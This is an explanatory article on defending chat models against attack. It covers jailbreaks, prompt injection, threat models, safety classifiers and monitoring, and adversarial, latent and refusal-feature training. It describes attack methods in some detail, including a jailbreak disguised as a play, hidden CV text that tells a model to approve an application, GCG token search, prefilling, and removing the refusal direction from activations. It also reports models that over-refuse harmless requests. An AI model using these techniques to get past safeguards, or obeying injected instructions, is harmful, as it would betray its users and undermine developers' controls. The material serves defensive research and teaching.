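# Defending chat models against attack with adversarial training, anomaly detection and reinforcement learning

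## Attacks on chat models and where each defence acts

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions, sometimes using tools such as a web browser. Carefully worded text can get around that training. A user may obtain an answer that the developer has forbidden, or a stranger may plant instructions in a web page that the model then follows against its user's wishes.

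Developers use three kinds of defence against attacks. In adversarial training, they construct inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them correctly. In detection, they check inputs, outputs or the model's internal computations for signs of an attack. An anomaly detector learns what normal cases look like and flags departures from them, while a safety classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

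### Training, refusals and the single stream of text

Developers build a chat model in stages, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. First, in pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an enormous quantity of internet text, much of it poor. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its developer would not want in a product. Supervised fine-tuning then repeats the same prediction task on a much smaller set of good example answers. Finally, people compare alternative answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

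Chat models learn to refuse mainly after pretraining, when the developer can show them examples of refusing forbidden requests and reward them for doing the same. Much of what the model learned from the internet remains, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still extract that knowledge.

A second weakness is that the model receives all its text as one continuous sequence of tokens, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, any web page it has fetched and its own earlier answers. Tags mark the source of each part, and training is supposed to make the model give the system prompt more authority than the user, and the user more than a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the tags work. They wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a small classifier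 that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), to tell the tags apart. When they applied the probe to text whose style and tag disagreed, it mostly identified the role that matched the style, and the tag had little effect.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers largely solved it with queries that keep commands and data strictly apart. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent solution, because a model only ever predicts the next token and has no separate category for instructions. If so, a defence can make attacks rarer or less damaging, but there may never be a complete fix.

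### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a chat model to give an answer its developer has forbidden. For example, the developer of a school's homework helper may have forbidden it to give out finished solutions. A pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the solutions aloud, and the model writes the play, solutions included. Here the user is attacking the developer's rule.

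A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The attacker is an outsider who may never have chatted with the model, while the recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing wrong.

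People use the term "prompt injection" to mean different things. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying it when they meant jailbreaking, and Vassilev and colleagues speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user's own text overrides the system prompt. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a 2026 taxonomy of attacks on language models, uses the term only for instructions that arrive through external sources such as files, web content and tool descriptions. It sorts these injections into 47 subtypes, and the largest group, with 19, concerns agents (models that act through tools).

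A jailbreak usually produces an answer that is objectionable in itself, so a filter can look for dangerous subject matter. But the hidden line in the CV makes a request any recruiter might legitimately make, and it is wrong only because of who wrote it. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who said attackers' aims could range from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to making it leak private email or credentials. A filter that checks only for dangerous topics would miss both.

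### What the attacker knows and controls

Security researchers specify such differences in a threat model, which states what attackers want, know and control, and what resources they have. Early work on image recognition could define the threat model very precisely. A typical one let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). Research on chat models almost never sets such a limit, because any text might produce a forbidden answer.

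Attackers can have several kinds of control. An attacker with query access can send messages to the model, which is enough to attempt a jailbreak. An attacker with what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control can alter a document or page that the model will later read, which is enough for a prompt injection. An attacker who controls the model itself can change its parameters and so train the refusals away. Anyone who downloads a model with openly released weights has this control.

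Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and seeing only the text that comes back, without weights, gradients or token probabilities. White-box access exposes the parameters and architecture, so the attacker can calculate which change to a prompt makes a forbidden answer more likely instead of finding it by trial and error. Gray-box access falls between the two, as when a service returns token probabilities along with its text. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because attackers can develop a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attack strings carry over.

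A defender's options also depend on their access to the model. According to *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a black-box defender can only filter or modify the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box defender can also retrain the model or monitor its internals. A company that rents a model over the internet therefore has to leave most adversarial training to the developer. The survey assumes that attackers cannot fine-tune the model, see its training data or write the opening of its answer. A good result under those limits is no evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who can do these things.

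### One message through a chat service

Adversarial training and reinforcement learning change a chat model's weights before release, so they have already acted by the time a user types a question and asks the model to read a web page. They add little or no computation to each answer.

The message first reaches an input filter, often a safety classifier, which can block it before the model runs. If it passes, the service adds it to the system prompt, where the developer may have included safety instructions. These are easy to add and fall outside the three families of defence. The model then fetches the page. A prompt injection enters at this point, after the filter has checked only the user's message, so the service has to screen fetched material as well to catch it.

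Detection can monitor a model's activations while it writes its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (July 2026) describes safeguards adapted to each of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, Sol and Terra run with classifiers that monitor activations during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer until a separate check either blocks or resumes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also uses activation probes, in a cascade with classifiers that read text.

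An output filter examines the text itself. In NeuralTrust's description of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, a fast classifier flags conversations that touch on cyberattacks or biology, and a slower model trained to reason about policy then decides whether the answer violates it. OpenAI also checks both inputs and generated outputs for its voice models, according to its *GPT-Live* system card.

Review continues after the user receives the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks which users break its rules, triggers automatic action at set thresholds and queues unclear cases for human reviewers, according to its *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*. It also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks (single strategies that work on most forbidden requests) and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of new ones. Anomaly detection is useful at this stage because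 an attack that can't be seen in a single message may show up across many. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack by trial and error, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal the attack early. Developers can add the attacks that reviewers find to the training data for the next version of the model.

Adversarial training and reinforcement learning can be used separately or together, because the first is a choice of training data (attacks) and the second is a way of updating the model (rewarding its better answers). A developer can collect jailbreaks, write a good refusal to each and fine-tune the model on the pairs without reinforcement learning. A developer can also run reinforcement learning on everyday questions that include no attacks. Combining the two means giving the model attacks and rewarding it for resisting them. OpenAI did something like this for the agent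 in its Atlas browser in October 2025. Stuckey's statement, as transcribed by Willison, mentions training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, alongside new systems to detect and block them. Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

### Attack success and false refusal

Tests of all these defences often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that a judge counts as successful. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Xu and colleagues write this decision as a function, Judge(R, P), which is true when the answer R fulfils the harmful request P. P is the original request, because the disguised version the attacker sent may hide the intent from the judge too.

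Attack success rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured over attempts or requests. Suppose a tester takes 100 forbidden requests and tries ten disguises on each. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the attack success rate is 5% of attempts and 50% of requests. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the rate over requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen inputs and outputs, cut the success rate over attempts from 86% to 4.4%, blocking 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have got through.

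A false refusal occurs when a model or filter blocks a harmless request. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but nobody would use it because its false refusal rate is 100%. Answering everything eliminates false refusals but leaves the model with no protection. Rando and colleagues also note that a model can be safe but useless, and add that usefulness is hard to measure when people use a chat model for almost anything. Even a 1% false refusal rate would block 10,000 messages a day on a service that receives a million harmless ones.

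Both numbers also depend on the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that many automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge along with the model. If a developer builds the same judge into the defence and blocks whatever it flags, the defence will automatically get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues object that the attack success rate doesn't measure whether an attack works again on a second run or on a different model. They add that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and so need different repairs.

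### From altered images to ChatGPT

Attacks of this kind are older than chat models. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could craft messages to evade the simple classifiers in spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues list this among several precursors. The modern field dates from 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to craft inputs that fool neural networks.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l. They found one for every image they tried, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Across 64 examples for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is too little to notice. In the examples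 they printed, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Another test used handwritten digits, and a network got none of the adversarial ones right, though it still classified about half correctly when ordinary noise had made them hardly readable. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by networks with a different design or different training data, an early sign of the transfer that now troubles the owners of closed chat models.

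Szegedy and colleagues also tried an early form of adversarial training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continuously replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data. This brought a small network's error on handwritten digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network with standard regularisation alone. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks and derived a fast way to generate the examples, so training on them took much less computation. Both groups reported lower error on the ordinary test set, which does not measure resistance to attack. In 2025, Rando and colleagues still called robustness to small image changes largely unsolved, and theoretical work on the problem continues in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer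 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Text was harder than images to attack by calculation. An attacker can change a pixel's value by a thousandth, but can only swap one word or character for another, and the result has to keep its meaning. Jia and Liang developed an early method for generating adversarial text, and many others followed. Chat models then let anyone who could type try a hand-written attack. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

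By March 2023 OpenAI was using adversarial training against jailbreaks, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report that Willison quotes. One chat model wrote text meant to make another break its rules, and the researchers added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that it would learn to ignore them. The quoted passage includes no measurement of how well this worked. Automated searches for attacks have since become much larger. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computation on one Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks, according to NeuralTrust, and the search continues while the models are in use.

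## Adversarial training on attack prompts

In 2023, OpenAI added successful jailbreaks to ChatGPT's training data, using a method that researchers had developed on images. The method's success depends heavily on how good the search for failures is, and that search is much harder in text than in images.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. The developer looks for the weights that achieve

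min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data.

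The inner step, the max, is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches S for the change that raises the loss most. The outer step, the min, is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that worst input. Ordinary training has no inner step and lowers the average loss on unaltered inputs. If the worst-case loss came close to zero, no change in S could fool the model on that data, though changes outside S still might.

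The inner step takes little computation for images. A pixel can change by any small amount, so one gradient calculation gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the model's output worse. Mądry and colleagues moved each pixel a small step in that direction, pulled back any that had left S, and repeated. They used seven such steps per image when training on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The loss has many separate peaks, so this search could miss the worst change, but when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the peaks it reached were all about equally high.

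Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their trained networks still classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR10 photographs correctly. When they trained a network on large image changes generated by a weaker attack with only one gradient step, it learned to handle those particular images but had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

### Why text is harder to search

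An attacker can only swap whole tokens, so gradients can suggest which swaps might help, but the attacker has to run the model to test them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search of this kind, adds a short string to a prompt, then repeatedly uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps, tests them and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token string. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, reports that GCG needed 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model.

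Researchers also have no agreed version of S for text. Changing every pixel of a photograph slightly leaves it looking the same, so its label still applies. In text, adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while an attacker can reword a forbidden request completely without changing its meaning. An S limited to small edits leaves out most real attacks, but an S containing every possible prompt is too large to search, and somebody would have to decide for each prompt whether the model should still refuse. Developers of chat models therefore train on whatever attacks they can produce, without the guarantee that the objective offered for images.

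### Fixed collections and attacks made during training

The simplest approach is to train on a fixed collection of attacks. This takes little compute because the search for attacks happens only once, before training starts. However, the attacks exploit weaknesses the model had at that point. After a few updates, the model may handle every attack in the collection and still fail on others.

The alternative is to generate attacks against the current weights inside the training loop, so that each update uses attacks that still work. Nasr and colleagues argue, based on past results in image recognition, that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the loop.

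*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on language models at Redwood Research. The system continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training snippets by hand, trying to get an injury past the classifier. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

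The training made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. On ordinary stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

Four months later, Ziegler was more critical. Posting as dmz (2022), he wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that never let an injury through. A colleague using the tool had needed only about 40 minutes to write a description of a gruesome death that the classifier rated 0.10% likely to be an injury. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to spot signs of the contractors' writing. The team had updated the model only once during the last round of attacks, so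 contractors could keep reusing the same trick. More frequent retraining would have forced them to find new ones.

As dmz points out, the experiment doesn't show that the method fails. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and couldn't fit the adversarial examples it trained on. Most of those examples were borderline cases, because contractors had no incentive to write blatant ones.

### One training loop, step by step

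Mazeika and colleagues put the attacker fully inside the loop. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), starts with a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each prompt x has a target t, a piece of text that the attack tries to make the model produce. They applied it to Mistral 7B, an openly released base model, and repeated these steps 500 times:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current weights, which makes the model more likely to produce t.
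3. Calculate two losses on the improved prompts. The "away" loss is −log(1 − p(t | x)), where p(t | x) is the probability of the model producing t after reading x. It is high when the attack is working. The "toward" loss is −log p(r | x), where r is a fixed refusal, and it is high when the model is unlikely to refuse.
4. Calculate a third loss on ordinary conversations, which is high when the model answers them badly.
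5. Add the three losses and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

After every 50 rounds, they also reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stayed varied.

Keeping the pool between rounds makes this practical. Generating eight new attacks in each of 500 rounds would have required 4,000 searches, which at 20 minutes each is more than 1,300 hours on an A100. R2D2 instead continues existing searches five steps at a time, and the whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours.

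Step 4 includes ordinary conversations because the first two losses contain no harmless requests, so a model could minimise both by giving the fixed refusal to every request. The third loss penalises this and also helps the model keep the general skills it needs for everyday questions.

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. Zephyr 7B is a better baseline for isolating the effect of R2D2, because it has the same base model and similar fine-tuning without R2D2. Compared with Zephyr, the R2D2 model was more robust to every attack tested, but the gains were smaller against PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model writes and refines readable prompts. Averaged over all attacks, Llama 2 7B Chat was still more robust than the R2D2 model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers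 may need to train on several kinds of attack.

Those models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Later work, including work on prompt injection, has had the same difficulty with attacks unlike those in training.

### Training against prompt injection

Developers can make training examples for prompt injection much more easily than for jailbreaks, because the right response is always to follow the user's instruction and ignore any instruction in the data, even a harmless one. A developer can paste an ordinary instruction from one example into the data of another and know the correct response without asking anyone to label it.

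Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *StruQ*. Their system's front end separates the prompt from the data with reserved tokens and strips imitations of those tokens from the data. They fine-tuned a base model on clean examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data that the target answer ignored. They aimed to teach the model to distinguish between sources, a distinction that Ye and colleagues found role tags alone often fail to enforce.

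An attack counted as successful if the model obeyed the hidden instruction. On Llama and Mistral models, every type of handwritten attack succeeded on less than 2% of attacked inputs. The results on Llama were mixed against automated searches, which were not used in training. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9%, but GCG's fell only from 97% to 58%.

*SecAlign* (2024) added a bad example to each good one. The model sees an input x with an injected instruction, a desirable answer y₁ that responds to the user and an undesirable answer y₂ that responds to the injection. Training then minimises

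−log σ( β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) )

where π gives the probability of an answer under the model in training and π₀ its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the original. The loss falls as the desirable answer becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the undesirable one less likely. This is direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers.

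*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious side effect of applying SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out office tasks with tools, the share of tasks completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data, and the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model returned an empty answer. Its attack success rate on the same test was 0%, because a model that returns an empty answer doesn't carry out the injected instruction either.

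Chen and colleagues made two changes. They put about half the injections at the beginning of the data, and they had the undefended model write the example answers so that training wouldn't also push it towards another model's style. The resulting model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, down from 14.7% for the undefended model. The rise in completed tasks is specific to Llama 3.3 70B, which had often looped or failed to call a tool before training. On Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026, the same method cut attack success from 26.7% to 2.2%, while completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

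The training injections were still simple and fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 47.1% of attacked inputs against the defended 70B model, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues later broke both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign with stronger attacks, some written by attackers trained with reinforcement learning. *SecAlign* had already suggested optimising new injections against the model at every step of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues list SecPO, an adversarial training method from 2026, among recent attempts to resist adaptive attacks.

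### Model size and computing power

Mazeika and colleagues compared models from six families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no link between size and robustness to attack within a family. Robustness varied widely between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly turned the models into classifiers, for example of spam or film reviews, so they could check automatically whether an attack had worked. Their attack success rate is the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On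 spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one about 50 times smaller.

Adversarial training had a more dependable effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated 200 attacks against the current model, added them to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but more computation in total, because each round required more.

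Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could maintain that rate by less than doubling theirs. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that sufficiently large models might take more computation to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's chat models.

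The position of the attack mattered here, as it did for SecAlign. Howe and colleagues always trained on attack strings at the end of the input. Larger models could still resist strings placed 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

### Changing how a model fails

The methods so far all try to prevent attacks from succeeding. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also try to make successful jailbreaks less useful to the attacker. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that looks valuable to an intruder. Here, it is an answer that stays on the forbidden topic and looks harmful but contains nothing usable.

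Simko and colleagues had an uncensored model write honeypot answers and compared 1,000 of them with 1,000 truly harmful ones. A panel of automated judges flagged 90.6% of the honeypots and 93.3% of the harmful answers. People saw a much larger difference, rating the honeypots 1.50 and the harmful answers 3.38 for practical usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4.

The training penalises both kinds of answer and adds a preference between them:

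−log σ( β (s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m) )

Here s is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer, and m is the margin by which s for the honeypot should exceed s for the real answer. Ideally the model should produce neither answer, but if an attack gets through, the useless honeypot should be more likely. An attacker who generates jailbreaks automatically then needs a better judge, or has to read the answers, to find out which answers are real.

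They added this training to two existing defences on two 8-billion-parameter models. One defence directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, and the other, circuit breaking, disrupts the activations associated with them. Across eight combinations of model, defence and attack, the attack success rate, averaged over four judges, fell in seven cases and by about 12 percentage points on average. It rose from 47.4% to 54.6% for circuit breaking on Llama 3 against an adaptive attacker. The team had chosen the settings using a different attack and had not adjusted them for this one.

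Successful attacks also produced less useful answers. On Qwen 3, people's ratings of practical usefulness fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with the first defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breaking. But making answers less useful can conflict with preventing successful attacks. In a separate test under one type of attack, the strongest preference setting raised the share of requests on which attacks succeeded from 58% to 66%, while the ratio of usable answers to successful attacks fell from 58% to 43%. A developer who cares mainly about severe harm might accept that trade-off. Honeypot training did not consistently help against attackers who could optimise the model's input directly on examples of usable harmful answers.

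### What the training costs

Most of the work in adversarial training comes before a model is released. Xu and colleagues note that every new model needs its own training run, with good data and people who know how to use it. The run can take little computation compared with pretraining. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues used 0.001% of the pretraining computation for adversarial training, and an attack's success rate fell from 50% to less than 10%.

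The effect on false refusals is harder to establish. Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier wrongly blocked 25.5% of harmless continuations before adversarial training and 24.5% after, so the training did not cause the high rate. The team had deliberately set the threshold so low that the classifier blocked anything it rated more than about 0.2% likely to describe an injury. When it blocked a sentence, the story generator could try another, and readers noticed almost no loss of quality, but a chat user whose harmless question is refused gets no replacement answer.

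Adversarial training usually reduces general ability a little. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3% for the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while a standard chat version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5. MT-Bench does not measure false refusals, so a model could do well on it and still refuse many borderline questions. Reported losses are smaller for the recent methods, at most about 1.5 percentage points on standard tests for honeypot training and 2.7 points across eight tests for the 70B Meta-SecAlign model. Chen and colleagues also let developers choose their own compromise by blending the defended and undefended weights, without further training.

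## Adversarial training on the model's internal representations

Most of R2D2's computation goes into searching for attack text. In 2024 several research groups published a shortcut that attacks the numbers inside the model instead of the words it reads. They tested it on models with at most about 8 billion parameters, all since superseded, so the percentages they reported are mainly of historical interest. Researchers were still comparing and improving the methods in 2026.

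### From words to numbers

A chat model begins by looking up each token of a prompt in a table and replacing it with an embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer of the network then computes new lists of numbers from these, the activations. Unlike a token, an embedding or an activation can change by any small amount, so the gradient method that works on pixels works here too. The attack looks for

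max over δ of log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

where x is a harmful request, E(x) its embeddings and ŷ a harmful answer to it. The change to the embedding of token i is δᵢ, and ε limits its length. Without a limit, the search could move the embeddings so far that they no longer represented the request.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a one-token request had the embedding (0.30, 0.50). Let the gradient of log p(ŷ) at that point be (3, −4), so that raising the first number or lowering the second makes the harmful answer more likely. The attack in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses only the signs of the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, this gives δ = (0.1, −0.1), which has a length of about 0.14. If the maximum length ε is 0.1, the attack has to shrink δ to about (0.07, −0.07),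 and the new embedding is (0.37, 0.43). The log-probability rises by roughly 3 × 0.07 + 4 × 0.07 = 0.49, so the harmful answer becomes about 1.6 times as likely. The attack then calculates the gradient at the new point and repeats the step.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that an embedding attack requires full access to the model, as with openly released weights. Nobody can carry one out through a chat service that accepts only text. Developers have full access to their own models, so they can use the attack in training and hope that the resulting resistance carries over to text attacks.

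### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). It perturbs the embeddings of the request, in ten steps, with ε between 0.05 and 0.1 relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

−log p(y | E(x) + δ) + log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

where y is a fixed refusal and y′ is a good answer to an ordinary request x′. These terms do the same jobs as the "toward", "away" and ordinary-conversation losses in R2D2. Once the toward or away loss falls below a cut-off, it almost stops affecting the weights, which prevents the training from pushing either one too far. A variant called CAPO uses a preference loss similar to SecAlign's and needs no ordinary conversations.

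Each attack in CAT takes ten forward passes (running the model) and ten backward passes (calculating a gradient), compared with 2,565 forward and five backward for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a whole training run needs at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. The saving in money is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a later method, estimates that training Zephyr 7B costs $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

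On 40 requests from HarmBench, PAIR succeeded on 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT and on 40% against the R2D2 model. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack from GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, an evolutionary search for jailbreaks. When the researchers ran CAPO on another model without the perturbations, the model did not become more resistant, so the gains did not come from the extra fine-tuning alone.

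However, the models had partly learned to recognise a style of request. HarmBench phrases its requests as commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and R2D2 tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests phrased as polite questions, whether or not the content was harmful. The problem was worse in R2D2, which answered only 30% of 40 harmless requests written in HarmBench's style in the *MixAT* tests, while a CAT model answered 97.5%.

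### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations in the middle of the network instead of embeddings. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues applied an untargeted version to language models. In this version, the attack pushes the model away from the correct answer without aiming at any particular wrong one. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, untargeted LAT sometimes helped a model forget hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in its training data.

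Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. They write the model as g(f(x)), where f turns the prompt x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer. The attack searches for a perturbation δ such that g(f(x) + δ) is a chosen harmful answer, and training then teaches the model to refuse despite δ. They expected this to work better than perturbing inputs because activations represent more abstract features, which might be closer to the harmful behaviour.

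They perturbed four layers spread through the network at once, each with its own size limit, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. The loss had toward and away terms, and for Llama 3 8B a third term penalised changes to the model's predictions on ordinary conversations. They also compared the result with plain refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss without perturbations:

| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
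|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| LAT | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

The figures are shares of attacked requests. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, but only LAT reduced the success of PAIR. The automated judge was too strict on the models. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from reading answers that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. Untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others.

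LAT took about nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama 2, R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes as LAT but only about 36 times as many GPU hours, which again suggests that counting passes exaggerates LAT's saving.

Others have had trouble reproducing these results. In the *MixAT* tests of the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, at least one of several attacks succeeded on 40% of requests. When the *MixAT* team trained its own version with the public code, that share was 67.5%. On Zephyr 7B, the team found that any LAT setting that made the model noticeably more robust also made it much less useful.

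### Refusal feature adversarial training

CAT and LAT still run a search for every training example. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) avoided this search in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* by using a direction in the activations that they could calculate from averages and apply to many requests. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single such direction. This direction, r, is the refusal feature, and it equals the average activation over a set of harmful requests minus the average over a set of harmless ones.

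Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of jailbreak and found that successful ones all moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to r, which made a harmful request look harmless to the model. When they reset the feature to its normal level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This suggested that a developer could imitate many different attacks by removing the feature:

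h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here h is an activation and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if r̂ is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), then h′ is (0, 2), which is h without its component along the refusal direction.

The training, ReFAT, minimises

−q log p(y | x, feature removed) − (1 − q) log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x′)

with y again a refusal and y′ a good answer to a harmless request. The feature is removed from a share q of the harmful examples, and the model has to learn to refuse without its most obvious sign of harm. Because the weights keep changing, Yu and colleagues recalculated r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This added only 50% more forward passes to ordinary fine-tuning and no backward passes, which made it about ten times cheaper than CAT or LAT by their count.

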